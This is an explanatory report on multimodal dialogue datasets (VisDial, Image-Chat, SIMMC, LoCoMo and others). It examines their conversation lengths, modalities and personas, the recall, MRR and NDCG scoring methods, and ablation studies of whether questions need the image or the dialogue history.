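# Limits of multimodal dialogue datasets: short conversations, missing modalities and fixed personalities

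## What multimodal dialogue datasets are and how models are scored on them

A multimodal dialogue dataset is a collection of conversations stored with something else the speakers had in front of them: a photograph, a video with its sound, or one speaker's actions in a simulated room. Researchers use these datasets to train conversational programs and to measure how well the programs reply. The most commonly used datasets appeared between 2016 and 2024.

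Shuster, Humeau and colleagues (2018) built one such dataset, *Image-Chat*, by pairing online workers to chat about photographs. In one conversation, they told the first speaker to be erratic and the second to be skeptical. The erratic speaker wonders what the difference is between the forest and the trees, then notices some dry pavement. The skeptical speaker doubts that this is a forest. The first speaker supposes there is more "lame pavement" on the other side, and the conversation ends there. To be tested on an exchange like this, a model receives the photograph, the word "skeptical" and the opening remark, and must choose the second speaker's reply from 100 sentences. The human speaker wrote one of them, and the other 99 come at random from elsewhere in the test set. The model scores only if it ranks the human's sentence first, which the best version of the researchers' model, TransResNet,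 did 50.3% of the time.

Papers in this field use some terms loosely. In this report, a turn is one speaker's uninterrupted contribution, so the conversation about the trees has three. A round is two turns, a question and its answer. A session is one sitting of a conversation that the same speakers resume later. A modality is a channel of information, such as text, image, video, sound, gaze or physical action. The dialogue history is everything said before the turn the model must produce, and the reference answer is what the human said at that point. A persona is a description of a speaker (facts, tastes or character) that a person or model is given to act out or must infer. Image-Chat's personas are single words called style traits.

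### The datasets that recur

*Multimodal Conversational AI* (Sundar and Heck, 2022) is a survey of the field that covers Image-Chat and the first five datasets below. The last three datasets are newer than the survey.

- VisDial: Das, Kottur and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Dialog*, had one person ask ten questions about a photograph that only the other person could see. The model takes the part of the one who answers.
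- AVSD: Alamri, Cartillier and colleagues (2019), in *Audio Visual Scene-Aware Dialog*, carried the ten-round format over to short home videos with sound.
- SIMMC: Moon, Kottur and colleagues (2020), in *Situated and Interactive Multimodal Conversations*, recorded shoppers talking to an assistant who can also act, for instance by turning a chair round to show its back. A successor, *SIMMC 2.0* (2021), keeps the shopping and has the user and the assistant look at the same scene.
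- CVDN: two people talk about finding the way through a simulated environment, and the model predicts the moves that lead to the goal.
- TEACh: the talk accompanies everyday household tasks in a simulated home. Researchers call this kind of conversation, in which at least one speaker acts in a physical or simulated space, embodied dialogue.
- MMDialog: Feng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *MMDialog*, gathered social media conversations in which a picture can turn up at any turn. The right reply may itself be a picture.
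- MPChat: Ahn, Song and colleagues (2023), in *MPCHAT*, used Reddit threads, and described each speaker by five pictures with captions from that person's own earlier posts.
- LoCoMo: Maharana and colleagues (2024) had pairs of artificial agents with personas converse over many sessions, sometimes sharing images. The tasks, as *AMA* (2026) lists them, are answering questions about the conversation, summarizing its events and generating replies that fit the shared images.

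### The reply a model should give

Sundar and Heck write the task common to all of this as one optimization problem. Let m be the message that the model has to answer and c the multimodal context, meaning whatever else is available to see, hear or know. The best response S is then the reply R with the highest probability:

S = argmax over R of p(R | f(c, m))

R may combine several modalities, such as a sentence and a picture. The function f stands for everything a system does with its inputs before it replies. Sundar and Heck divide that work into five tasks: encoding each modality as numbers (representation), combining the encodings (fusion), mapping one modality to another (translation), finding which parts of different modalities correspond (alignment), and using a modality with plenty of data to help learn one with little (co-learning).

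For a conversation of T turns, the probability is a product with one factor per reply, each depending on the replies before it:

p(r | c, m) = p(r₁ | c, m) × p(r₂ | r₁, c, m) × … × p(r_T | r₁, …, r_(T−1), c, m)

This form of the formula contains only a single message m, so it leaves out anything the partner says later. Further on, Sundar and Heck give a version for dialogue that replaces m with a history of all earlier messages and replies.

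The product matters because the best first reply depends on what can follow it. Suppose a shopper wants to see black couches, and the assistant can either show some at once or first ask for a price range, with hypothetical probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. If the conversation stops there, showing couches scores higher. If it continues for one more reply, and the likeliest continuation has probability 0.3 after showing and 0.6 after asking, the products are 0.15 and 0.24, so asking scores higher. When T = 1, as with a single question about a picture, there is only one factor, so there are no later replies for the first one to help or harm.

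A context c that holds only an image costs something different. Take a question that came up in AVSD, whether the woman in the video says anything. Write s for the sound that the model does not receive. The best it can then do is to average over the sounds that might have gone with the picture:

p(r | image, m) = Σ over s of p(s | image, m) × p(r | image, s, m)

If women in such scenes speak half the time, even a perfect model without sound will get half of these questions wrong. More training pictures would not help, since the input lacks the information. How much accuracy the model loses depends on how often people talk about what is missing. In AVSD, where the speakers knew there was sound, Alamri and colleagues found questions about it in 57% of the conversations.

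A persona, z, enters the formula as part of c. When people talk, a speaker's manner at turn i depends partly on how the partner has just behaved, so z would need a value for each turn, zᵢ, and a rule for updating it. If z is constant, there is no such rule to learn. The words of a reply can still respond to the partner's words, as the skeptical speaker's do, and a human playing the part may soften or sharpen it a little. But the label the model receives stays "skeptical" whether the partner is friendly, hurt or bored.

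### Three limits of Image-Chat

Sundar and Heck picked out Image-Chat as the dataset that fits their objective directly, because it treats dialogue as open-ended talk about something the speakers see. They then listed three assumptions that keep it from going further:

1. Every conversation stops after three turns, so no reply can depend on something said much earlier.
2. The dataset has no modality besides text and images.
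3. A speaker's personality does not change with the replies that came before, whereas people tend to pick up on a partner's personality and reciprocate it.

Reciprocity, in the sense of the third point, is a speaker's adjustment of tone, openness or manner in response to the partner's.

Another reason they rated the question-answering datasets lower is that a model trained only to answer learns just one of the four kinds of speech act in Bach and Harnish's 1979 classification. Answers are all constatives, which state how things are. The other three kinds are directives, which try to get the hearer to do something; commissives, which commit the speaker to something, such as promises and offers; and acknowledgments, such as greetings, thanks and apologies.

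The argument holds well for VisDial, where Das and colleagues did not allow the person answering to ask anything back. However, half the turns in VisDial are questions, which Bach and Harnish class as directives. A researcher could train a model on those turns, although the standard test has the model answer. The restriction is weaker in SIMMC, where the assistant may reply to a request for tables by asking what color the shopper has in mind.

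Sundar and Heck chatted with TransResNet themselves and printed five of the conversations. The model referred to things that were not in the picture, answered questions badly and lost track as the conversation went on. In the longest, which has eleven turns, the model had the trait "angry" and gave the same retort about what counts as artistic three times, until its partner asked why it was repeating itself. Sundar and Heck suspect that such problems reflect Image-Chat's assumptions, together with the absence of co-learning, but they ran no experiment to check. Testing whether the three limits cause the failures would mean training the same model on longer conversations, or on conversations with more modalities, and seeing whether the failures went away.

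These faults may instead come from the way the model works. The TransResNet that Sundar and Heck describe doesn't write its own replies but picks the stored sentence that best fits the photograph, the trait and the history. When people judged its replies, Shuster and colleagues had it choose from some 356,000 training sentences. It can easily pick the same sentence three times in a row, and that sentence was written about a different photograph. Both faults could appear no matter how long the training conversations were.

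### Candidate ranking and its three scores

Grading a free-form reply automatically is hard because a good reply may share no words with the reference reply. Das and colleagues avoided this problem with candidate ranking, in which the model ranks a fixed list of possible replies instead of writing one. A VisDial list holds the reference answer, the answers to 50 similar questions about other pictures, the 30 most popular answers in the dataset ("yes", "no", "2", "white") and random ones to make up 100. Models that write word by word can also rank the candidates, using the probability they assign to each. AVSD, SIMMC and MPChat also use 100 candidates. But lists differ in difficulty. Image-Chat's wrong candidates are random, while half of VisDial's were chosen to be plausible, so a score on one is a poor guide to a score on the other.

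Recall@k is the share of cases in which the reference answer is among the model's top k candidates. For N cases, with rankᵢ the position of the reference answer in case i:

recall@k = (number of cases with rankᵢ ≤ k) / N

Suppose a model ranks candidate answers to four questions, and the reference answers come 1st, 2nd, 5th and 20th. Its recall@1 is 1/4, or 25%, and its recall@5 is 3/4, or 75%. Its recall@10 is also 75%, because the last reference answer is outside the top 10. A model that ranks 100 candidates at random has an expected recall@1 of 1%.

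MRR, the mean reciprocal rank, gives partial credit for near misses:

MRR = (1/N) × Σ 1/rankᵢ

For the same four questions, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05) / 4, or about 0.44. Changes in rank matter most near the top of the list. Moving an answer from 2nd to 1st place adds 0.125 to this average, while moving one from 20th to 10th adds 0.0125. Random ordering of 100 candidates gives an MRR of about 0.05. The best model in the original VisDial paper reached an MRR of 0.597, with a recall@1 of 45.55% and a recall@10 of 85.37%.

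Both scores recognize one right answer, and a list of 100 often contains several. *History for Visual Dialog* (2020) gives the example of "Nope", "No", "None" and "Cannot be seen". NDCG, normalized discounted cumulative gain, credits every acceptable candidate. As Das, Parikh and Batra (2019), in *Response to "Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue"*, explain, four people judged each of the 100 candidates, and a candidate's relevance is the fraction of the four who marked it correct. K is the number of candidates that at least one of them accepted. *A Revised Generative Evaluation of Visual Dialogue* (2020) writes out the formula, with ρᵢ for the relevance of the candidate that the model puts in place i:

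DCG@K = Σ from i = 1 to K of ρᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG@K = DCG@K / (DCG@K of the ideal order)

Suppose the judges accepted three candidates: "no" with relevance 1, "nope" with 0.75 and "cannot be seen" with 0.25. K is 3. A model ranks "yes" first, "no" second and "nope" third. Its DCG is 0/1 + 1/1.585 + 0.75/2, or 1.006. The ideal order would score 1/1 + 0.75/1.585 + 0.25/2, or 1.598, so the NDCG is about 0.63. If the human in the recording said "nope", the same ranking has a reciprocal rank of 1/3 and adds nothing to recall@1. The model in *Image-Question-Answer Synergistic Network for Visual Dialog* (Guo, Xu and Tao, 2019) scored an NDCG of 57.88% in the 2018 Visual Dialog Challenge, higher than the other entries.

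Ranking does not suit every dataset. Moon and colleagues also check whether a SIMMC model chose the same action as the human assistant, and compare the wording of its replies with the recorded ones. In MMDialog, a model may write a sentence where the human posted a picture, so Feng and colleagues measure how closely the sentence matches the picture using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

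### Replay scoring

VisDial, AVSD, SIMMC and Image-Chat use replay scoring, which marks each of a model's replies against a recorded conversation. When a VisDial model answers the seventh question, for example, the history it receives contains the human's six earlier answers instead of its own. The model's earlier replies, right or wrong, therefore don't affect the rest of the conversation.

Replay scoring replaces the model's earlier replies r₁, …, r_(i−1) in Sundar and Heck's product with the recorded ones, then scores each factor separately. A ten-round conversation therefore becomes ten separate tests of one reply each, with a longer history in each successive test. The advantage of asking about price over showing couches came entirely from the next reply, so it can no longer appear in the score, however many turns the recording has.

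Moon and colleagues accepted this for SIMMC because starting each turn from the recorded history keeps the conversation within the dataset and reduces the need for a simulated user, a program that plays the human side. They note that this method doesn't encourage a model to learn several equally valid ways to reach what the user wants. In their couch example, showing a few couches and asking about price are both sensible, but only one matches the recording. Their own models often confused searching the catalog with taking no catalog action, which is roughly the choice between showing and asking.

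### From training material to tests

In 2016, a VisDial model learned its vocabulary from VisDial itself. Two years later, Shuster and colleagues used Image-Chat only for the last stage of training TransResNet. They first trained its text encoder on 1.7 billion pairs of Reddit utterances, nearly five thousand times the number of utterances in Image-Chat's training set, and used an image encoder already trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures.

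General-purpose models learn from trillions of words of text and large stocks of images, while all the questions and answers in VisDial come to about ten million words. Multimodal dialogue datasets now serve mainly to test such models. LoCoMo is the clearest example. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) keeps every LoCoMo conversation and question out of training in order to test its method on unseen material. *MemMark* (2026) runs each system it compares on the same ten LoCoMo conversations, which make up the entire public release and are far too few to train a model on. It uses only the questions about memory and omits the task of generating replies to images.

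LoCoMo is only one dataset, and someone building a small specialized model may still train on MMDialog or SIMMC. For a general model, the three-turn conversations in Image-Chat probably do little to limit what it learns about talking to people, but they do limit which of its abilities Image-Chat can test.

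## What the datasets contain: counts of turns, modalities and personalities

Image-Chat conversations are short, at three turns, but MPChat, also in common use, averages only 2.8. MMDialog averages 4.56, and the LoCoMo conversations that researchers now use for testing average nearly 600. Length depends mainly on whether people or language models wrote the conversations. In the table below, language models generated all the conversations that average more than twenty turns.

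*PhotoChat* (Zang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) contains some 12,000 collected chats in which one person sends the other a photo. *STARK* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses ChatGPT and image generators to produce conversations that resume over several sessions. *LongMP-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains long, generated conversations in which the user's tastes and habits change. Li and colleagues also counted the turns in several earlier datasets, and the table uses their totals for STARK. The PhotoChat average comes from Feng and colleagues. The table gives all lengths in turns, counting each round as two.

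| Dataset | Year | Source | Turns per conversation | Sessions | Modalities besides text | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDial | 2016 | Crowd workers | 20 | 1 | Photograph | None |
| Image-Chat | 2018 | Crowd workers | 3 (test), 1.9 (training) | 1 | Photograph | One-word style trait |
| AVSD | 2019 | Crowd workers | 20 | 1 | Video with sound | None |
| SIMMC | 2020 | Paired workers | 15.2 (furniture), 10.8 (fashion) | 1 | Virtual showroom or images, actions | None |
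| SIMMC 2.0 | 2021 | Machine self-play, reworded by people | 10.4 | 1 | Rendered shop scene | None |
| PhotoChat | 2021 | Crowd workers | 12.7 | 1 | One photo, sent during the chat | None |
| MMDialog | 2022 | Social media | 4.56 | 1 | Photos at any turn | None |
| MPChat | 2023 | Social media (Reddit) | 2.8 | 1 | Photograph | Five captioned pictures |
| Stark | 2024 | Language model, image generators | 58.2 | 5.6 | Images | Generated profile and face |
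| LoCoMo | 2024 | Language models, checked by people | 304.9 or 588.2 | 19.3 or 27.2 | Images | Written description |
| LongMP-Bench | 2026 | Language models, edited by people | 153.3 | 14.0 | Images | Text and photos, changing over time |

### Most Image-Chat training conversations have fewer than three turns

The three turns that Sundar and Heck criticized are exact for Image-Chat's test set, where Shuster and colleagues count 29,991 utterances in 9,997 conversations. The training set, which is what a model learns from, is thinner:

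355,862 utterances / 186,782 conversations ≈ 1.9

The totals also limit how many training conversations can reach a third turn. Each conversation has one opening remark, so 355,862 − 186,782 = 169,080 of the turns are replies. Reaching a third turn takes two replies, so at most 84,540 conversations, or 45%, can do so. That maximum is possible only if all the others consist of just an opening remark, and conversations that stop at two turns lower it.

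At least 55% of Image-Chat's training conversations are shorter than the ones in its test set, and just over half of the training utterances are opening remarks rather than replies. This also matters for the complaint about fixed personalities, because a change in a speaker's manner can only show once that speaker has spoken twice, which happens at most 84,540 times in training. Most conversations would be too short for reciprocity even if the traits allowed it.

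### Why paid conversations stop where they do

Shuster and colleagues collected the turns of each Image-Chat conversation separately, not through live chat. For the second turn, they gave a worker five photographs, each with a stranger's comment and a trait to act out, and asked for one response to each. For the third, they gave a worker five photographs, each with a comment and a response, and asked the worker to imagine having written the comment and to answer the "friend" who had responded. The first and third turns may therefore come from different workers.

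Each extra turn collected this way requires another batch of paid tasks. A fourth turn for each of Image-Chat's 201,779 photographs would have required about 40,000 more tasks, so cost is the most likely reason the conversations stop at three turns.

Das and colleagues paired people live for VisDial on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The marketplace couldn't put two workers into one job, so they built their own messaging system. It let a pair finish after 20 messages, or ten rounds. If one worker dropped out, the other continued alone up to ten messages and received full pay, and the system discarded the text and posted the photograph again. VisDial's ten rounds therefore reflect where the job ended and don't show when two curious people would have run out of questions.

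In PhotoChat, one worker in each chat received a randomly chosen photo and had to steer the conversation to a point where sharing it made sense, according to *Building Multimodal AI Chatbots* (2023). *VDialogUE* (2023) reports that this took seven turns on average. Friends generally have a reason to send a photo before they start typing, so the build-up in PhotoChat may be longer and more contrived than in ordinary chat.

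For the first version of SIMMC, Moon and colleagues connected two workers, gave one of them a goal such as shopping for a table, and let the conversation run until that person felt it had succeeded. They dropped furniture conversations of fewer than four rounds, and the longest has fourteen. Sundar and Heck list both versions of SIMMC as machine self-play, in which programs supply both sides of the conversation, but this is true only of the second version.

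For *SIMMC 2.0*, a program first picked a series of goals, such as browsing, getting information and refining the search. A simulated shopper drew each request from a probability distribution and a simulated assistant answered it, until they had met every goal or reached a maximum number of turns. People then reworded each line while looking at the scene, but no person chose what the shopper would ask next or decided that an answer was disappointing. A model trained on these conversations can therefore learn many ways to ask for a jacket but much less about how a customer reacts to poor service.

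### Free conversations are short too

MMDialog's conversations average only 4.56 turns, even though social media posts cost nothing per turn and the dataset excludes conversations shorter than three turns, the maximum in Image-Chat. To collect them, Feng and colleagues started from 4,184 popular hashtags, looked for posts with at least one image and followed the replies in both directions.

MPChat's conversations are shorter. Ahn and colleagues started from a comment by a Reddit user whose persona they had already assembled and traced it back to the original post, allowing up to 20 turns before the comment. The dataset has 42,531 utterances in 15,000 conversations, so a typical conversation is a post, a comment and an answer. In both datasets the limit comes from how people use the sites, or at least from what a crawler can collect, since it misses anything users continue in private messages.

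Language models can produce long conversations at almost no cost. To build Stark, Lee and colleagues gave ChatGPT an age, a gender, a birthplace and a place of residence, and had it write a persona, a short life story, a sequence of events and finally the sessions, one after another. They kept only conversations with four to six sessions. A Stark session averages 10.5 turns, fewer than a PhotoChat conversation. A session has about 11 turns in LongMP-Bench and 21.6 in the current version of LoCoMo. Conversations in these new datasets are long because they have many sessions, and a single session is no longer, or barely longer, than a VisDial conversation.

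For *REALTALK*, Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) had ten people chat in pairs for 21 days and required each to send at least 50 messages a day. The conversations average 894 turns, about one and a half times as many as LoCoMo's. But the dataset has only ten conversations, compared with 93,000 in Stark, and here too the researchers partly set the length, because they imposed a daily quota.

### Which modalities are really there

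The datasets differ less in their modalities than in their number of turns. Those in the table contain only text and pictures, except for the shopping datasets, which also record the assistant's actions, and AVSD, which includes the sound of the video under discussion. The speakers' own voices appear only in a side collection of 1,300 SIMMC furniture conversations, in which Moon and colleagues had workers exchange audio messages. None of the datasets, including Image-Chat, records the speakers' faces, gaze or gestures as they talk.

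Photo posts on social media have no sound. Feng and colleagues found some conversations with richer material, but they discarded those with animated GIFs or with videos that they could not download immediately. They also replaced emojis with words, so the dataset can't be used to test whether a model understands the emojis themselves, even if the words mean the same.

The datasets listed with "images" in the table also use them in very different ways. In VisDial, the questioner can't see the photograph and gets a one-line caption instead. Das and colleagues first tried a heavily blurred copy, but this led to questions about what the pink patch in the corner was. For Stark, ChatGPT wrote the conversation with a description wherever someone shares a picture, and other software then generated or found an image to match. For LongMP-Bench, Li and colleagues started from real photographs but gave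 the language model captions of them to write from.

A reply written from a description of a picture is unlikely to depend on details that only the picture contains, which ought to limit how much a model can gain from looking at it. SIMMC allows a model to avoid looking altogether, since Moon and colleagues supply a log of the items in view. They did so to separate the problem of combining modalities from that of recognizing furniture.

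### What counts as a personality

Six of the eleven datasets in the table have no persona. The other five vary widely in how much detail they give about their speakers, and Image-Chat gives the least, a single word. Chen, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Trends in Personalized Dialogue Generation*, reviewed 22 datasets, nearly all text only, and found three ways of representing a persona: descriptive sentences, lists of attributes such as age and location, and a user's identity with a history of past comments. Descriptive sentences are the most common, and PersonaChat, the dataset that most of the field uses, gives each speaker about five. MPChat is the only one of the 22 that adds pictures. Image-Chat's one-word style trait fits none of the three types.

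Shuster and colleagues used 215 traits, sorted into positive ones such as "sweet", neutral ones such as "solemn" and negative ones such as "fickle". For each photograph they drew two at random before anyone wrote any dialogue, so the traits reflect neither the picture nor the partner. There are 215 × 214 = 46,010 ways to give the first and second speakers different traits. If all were equally likely, each combination would occur about four times in the training set, often in dialogues without a third turn.

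Two of the newer datasets, Stark and LongMP-Bench, let a persona change. Of the changes that Stark's event sequences make to a speaker's experiences, 17.1% revise an earlier experience and the rest add a new one. Li and colleagues nevertheless mark Stark's personas as static and describe only LongMP-Bench's as evolving. A LongMP-Bench user might try rock climbing in February, sprain a wrist and lose interest by October. Both datasets fix such events before the language model writes the conversation, so the user would give up climbing however the other speaker behaved. Personas in these datasets therefore change over time, unlike those in Image-Chat, but not in response to the other speaker.

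The social media conversations might contain unlabeled reciprocity, since real people wrote them to each other for their own reasons. A model could in principle learn from it, but conversations averaging 2.8 or 4.56 turns would provide little material.

### Counts that disagree

Papers report different lengths for the same dataset, sometimes by a factor of two. For VisDial, the lengths differ because the papers count in different units. Das and colleagues count ten question-answer pairs, while *ContextQFormer* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 turns for the same conversations.

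The units are more confusing in TMDialog, the dataset that Lei and colleagues introduce. They report an average of 4.83 turns for its generated training conversations in one table, but 9.1 in the table comparing it with VisDial. The 4.83 probably counts rounds, which would make 9.66 turns, and the 9.1 is probably an estimate from the 50 conversations they sampled. VisDial's conversations are about twice as long as TMDialog's, because the familiar "ten" for VisDial counts rounds, so comparing it directly with 9.1 would wrongly suggest that the two are about equal.

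LoCoMo exists in two versions. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes 50 conversations averaging 304.9 turns over 19.3 sessions. *AMA* describes the current public release, which has 10 conversations averaging 27.2 sessions of 21.6 turns, or about 588 turns per conversation. The public release has only about 5,900 turns in total, compared with 15,200 in the larger version. Papers still use both descriptions. In June 2026 *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) gave an average of about 300 turns, and in October *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* gave 600. Applying the lower figure to the public release understates by about half how much a model has to remember. More seriously, *Hindsight is 20/20* calls the conversations human-human, although language models wrote both sides.

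For PhotoChat, Feng and colleagues report an average of 12.71 turns per conversation, Lee and colleagues 11.56 and *VDialogUE* 9.5. Some of the difference may come from whether a paper counts consecutive messages from one person as one turn or several. *VDialogUE* also reports 6.33 tokens (words or parts of words) per turn, which fits badly with its 9.5 turns. *Building Multimodal AI Chatbots* reports 80.4 tokens per conversation, and dividing that by 6.33 gives 12.7 turns, so the 6.33 evidently belongs with the higher count.

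### Whether the talk fits the picture

Assessments of Image-Chat's quality also differ. Shuster and colleagues had separate annotators check part of the dataset, and they judged that 92.8% of the utterances clearly fitted the photograph, 83.1% fitted the personality trait and 80.5% fitted both. Lei and colleagues sampled 50 items and rated only 56% of them "meaningful or related to the image", compared with 94% for VisDial and 98% for their own dataset, TMDialog.

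Sampling error can't explain the gap, because 28 passing conversations out of 50 give a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 70%. One team judged single utterances and the other judged whole conversations. If a conversation passes only when all three of its utterances fit the photograph, and each fits independently of the others, the expected share is 0.928³, or about 80%, which is still above that interval.

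That leaves the standard and the people applying it. Lei and colleagues were presenting a rival dataset, which was rated highest, and their criterion as worded should have been easy to meet. Shuster and colleagues also had an interest in the result, but they asked a more precise question of people who hadn't written the utterances. Their figure is the better evidence on whether a remark suits its photograph. It is not evidence on whether the second remark is a sensible answer to the first, because they didn't ask that. Image-Chat's workers wrote their turns in separate tasks, so a conversation could well be incoherent even if every line fits the picture. This may partly explain the lower rating.

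Lei and colleagues also dismiss VisDial, saying that its rounds are unrelated to one another. Das and colleagues had already tested this. They trained a language model to predict each question from the previous question and answer, then gave it conversations in their original order and with the rounds shuffled. If the rounds were unrelated, both orders should be equally predictable. Picking the more predictable order as the original was correct 73.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same method was correct 61.0% of the time on film dialogue and 52.8% on a dataset of separate questions about photographs.

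VisDial's rounds follow from one another, though perhaps not over long stretches. Das and colleagues labeled the topics of 400 questions about 40 photographs and found an average of 4.55 topics in ten rounds, or about two questions per topic. A model may therefore seldom need to remember more than two or three of a conversation's ten rounds.

Researchers can find out whether a model needs the picture or the earlier rounds of a conversation only by removing them and scoring the model again. Counting turns doesn't show this, because a tenth round adds the same length to a VisDial conversation whether its question makes sense alone or depends on the second round. Counting modalities has the same limitation. Every Image-Chat conversation comes with a photograph, yet by the third turn Shuster and colleagues' model picked the right reply almost as often without it.

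## Visual Dialog with the picture or the conversation removed

Someone looking at a VisDial photograph can usually answer a question about it without having read the earlier rounds. Two teams checked this by hand in 2020 and found that 11% and 19% of questions need the dialogue history, or one or two of the ten questions in a conversation. The field took more than three years to produce these estimates, partly because the results of the first ablations (experiments that remove an input) depended on the models as much as on the data.

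### Why the questioner could not see the photograph

When collecting VisDial, Das and colleagues hid the photograph from the questioner so that the questions would not reveal their answers. In VQA, an older dataset of single questions about pictures, people wrote their questions while looking at the picture, so they tended to ask about a clock tower only if there was one. Answering "yes" to every VQA question that begins "Do you see a" gives 87% accuracy on those questions. VisDial's questioners saw only a caption and were told to ask questions that would help them imagine the scene. Of the yes-or-no answers they received, 47% were "yes".

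Das and colleagues also expected the history to matter. Pronouns appear in 38% of VisDial's questions and in 98% of its conversations, and a model can't answer "What is she doing?" without identifying who "she" is. They expected the history to clarify the questions but not to contain the answers, since people rarely ask for information they have just heard.

### People answering with less information

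To see how much each input contributes, Das and colleagues had people rank candidate answers, as the model does. They took questions from all ten rounds, with 100 random photographs for each round, and had three people rank the answers to each question. Some people saw the question with both the photograph and the history, some with only one of them, and some with neither. Ranking 100 candidates would have been too tedious, so each list had ten answers, made up of the reference answer and the nine that one of the researchers' own models had ranked highest.

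The table shows the results alongside the same model's scores when Das and colleagues removed its inputs. The model ranked the usual 100 candidates, so scores can be compared between rows within a column, but not between the columns for people and for the model.

| Available besides the question | People, recall@1 | People, recall@5 | Model, recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.10% | 67.37% | 41.24% |
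| History | 30.31% | 70.53% | 41.75% |
| Photograph | 46.12% | 82.54% | 43.33% |
| Photograph and history | 48.03% | 83.76% | 43.82% |

Adding the photograph to the bare question raised people's recall@1 by 21 points and the model's by two. Adding the conversation history raised people's recall@1 by five points when they couldn't see the photograph and by two when they could. With about 3,000 rankings in each condition, a difference of two points could be due to chance. Random guessing puts the reference answer in the top five of ten half the time, so the recall@5 figures are less impressive than they look.

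People badly needed the photograph to answer VisDial's questions, but the model gained little from having it. The model's small drop in performance without the photograph is therefore weak evidence about whether the questions require one.

Das and colleagues also wrote that people outperform the best machine even without looking at the image. That is true of recall@5, where people with only the history scored 70.53% and the best model, with all the inputs, scored 69.39% on the same ten candidates, but not of recall@1, where the model scored 36.86% and people scored 30.31%. Models trained to rank can learn regularities in how the candidate lists are made, as Das and colleagues acknowledge, and people seeing a list for the first time have no chance to do so.

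The workers said the conversation history described the scene, helped them interpret small or half-hidden objects, and showed how the answerer tended to phrase things. Knowing the answerer's phrasing helps only because a list of candidate answers may contain several wordings of the same answer. It helps workers pick the reference answer but doesn't help them know what is in the photograph.

### A method that trained in two seconds

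In 2018 a much simpler program seemed to show that neither the photograph nor the history was necessary. Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue*, used canonical correlation analysis, a statistical technique from 1936, to match questions directly to answers. It works as follows:

1. Existing software, FastText, represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, with similar lists for related words. Averaging over the words of a question gives one list, q, for the whole question. An answer gets a list, a, in the same way.
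2. The method then looks for two matrices, W_Q and W_A, that transform these lists so that questions and their own answers line up as closely as possible across the training data. In symbols, it maximizes corr(W_Qᵀq, W_Aᵀa).
3. This has an exact solution, an eigenvalue problem that a computer solves in one go, so there is no need for the repeated small adjustments that train a neural network.
4. At test time, the method transforms the new question and its 100 candidate answers and ranks the candidates by how closely each one's direction matches the question's (cosine similarity).

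In effect, the method learns to match "How many" with numbers and "What color" with colors. It has about 180,000 adjustable values, compared with 17 to 24 million in the neural networks of the time. Training took 2.0 seconds on an ordinary processor, while one of those networks took about 200,000 seconds, or more than two days.

Massiceti and colleagues emphasized mean rank, the average position of the reference answer in the list, where lower is better. Their method scored 16.21. A model from the original VisDial paper that received the photograph and the full history scored 16.79, and the best competing model in their comparison scored 14.23.

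All those competing models were generative, meaning they write answers word by word. Models trained specifically to rank answers did far better. In the original paper, the best of them had a mean rank of 5.46, and one given only the question had 7.08.

Methods with the same mean rank can also differ greatly in how often they rank the reference answer first. Suppose one model ranks it first for three questions and 61st for a fourth, while another ranks it 16th every time. Both have a mean rank of 16, but the first has an MRR of 0.75 and the second 0.06. The new method was more like the second model, because it seldom ranked the reference answer first or very low.

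Das and colleagues focused on this in their 2019 reply. The method's MRR was 0.303, compared with 0.524 for the VisDial model it had beaten on mean rank, and its recall@1 was 16.77%, compared with 42.28%. Its MRR was also lower than the 0.505 of their generative model that saw only the question. Even a baseline that ignored the question and ranked answers higher if they were common in the training data reached 0.374.

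These figures refute the claim that the method was close to the state of the art, but they support the broader complaint about VisDial. A model given neither the photograph nor the conversation history scored 0.505, and the full model scored 0.524. Das and colleagues pointed out that they had already reported this small gap in the original paper, and they conceded that the dataset "likely has many biases and trivial correlations". They thought a better test would pair a person with a model and measure whether the person achieved some goal, but it would be expensive.

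In a later version of their paper, Massiceti and colleagues replied that a low score needn't mean a bad answer. For the question "Does she have long hair?", their method ranked the reference answer, "No", 41st and "No, it is short hair" first. They also split each list of candidate answers into better-matched and worse-matched groups, and found the reference answer in the better-matched group 87% of the time.

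The hair example is a fair criticism of scoring with a single right answer. But it doesn't show that the method can do the task, because the method would give the same ranking for a woman with hair to her waist. The 87% is also weak evidence, because the method's own correlations were used to determine which candidates counted as well matched.

Their best evidence came from public demonstrations of two published neural models. They gave the models a photograph of a man and a woman sitting in front of a mural. When they asked how old the baby was, the answer was "About 2 years old", and when they asked how many cows there were, it was "Three". The photograph showed no baby or cows, so the answers must have come from the wording of the questions.

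### Counting the questions that need the history

None of this settled how many questions depend on earlier rounds. Agarwal and colleagues, in *History for Visual Dialog*, asked people directly. They showed workers a photograph and one question, without the conversation, and had them say whether they could answer it. With a photograph of a dog and a boat, for example, "Are there any dogs in the image?" needs no history, but "What is its color?" does. Three workers judged each question. On 885 of the 1,035 questions, at least two agreed:

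| Workers' judgment | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Can answer confidently from the photograph | 594 | 67% |
| Need the earlier conversation | 97 | 11% |
| Can answer using common sense | 94 | 11% |
| Can only guess | 59 | 7% |
| Can't tell | 34 | 4% |
| Question not relevant to the photograph | 7 | 1% |

Kim, Tan and Bansal (2020), in *Modality-Balanced Models for Visual Dialogue*, ran a similar check on 1,000 questions from 100 photographs. Two annotators reviewed every question, and both judged the photograph enough to answer 81% of them. The remaining 19% counted as needing the conversation history. In a separate sample of 200 questions, the history alone was enough to answer only two.

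Differences in method probably explain much of the gap between 11% and 19%. Kim and colleagues counted every disagreement as a need for history, which raised their figure. Agarwal and colleagues dropped disagreements and let workers choose "guess" or "common sense", which lowered theirs. Kim and colleagues also gave the reference answer to their annotators, who could check that it followed from the photograph. The workers in the other study had only their own confidence to go on, and they could be confident even when they had misunderstood the question, for example by picking the wrong dog in the photograph.

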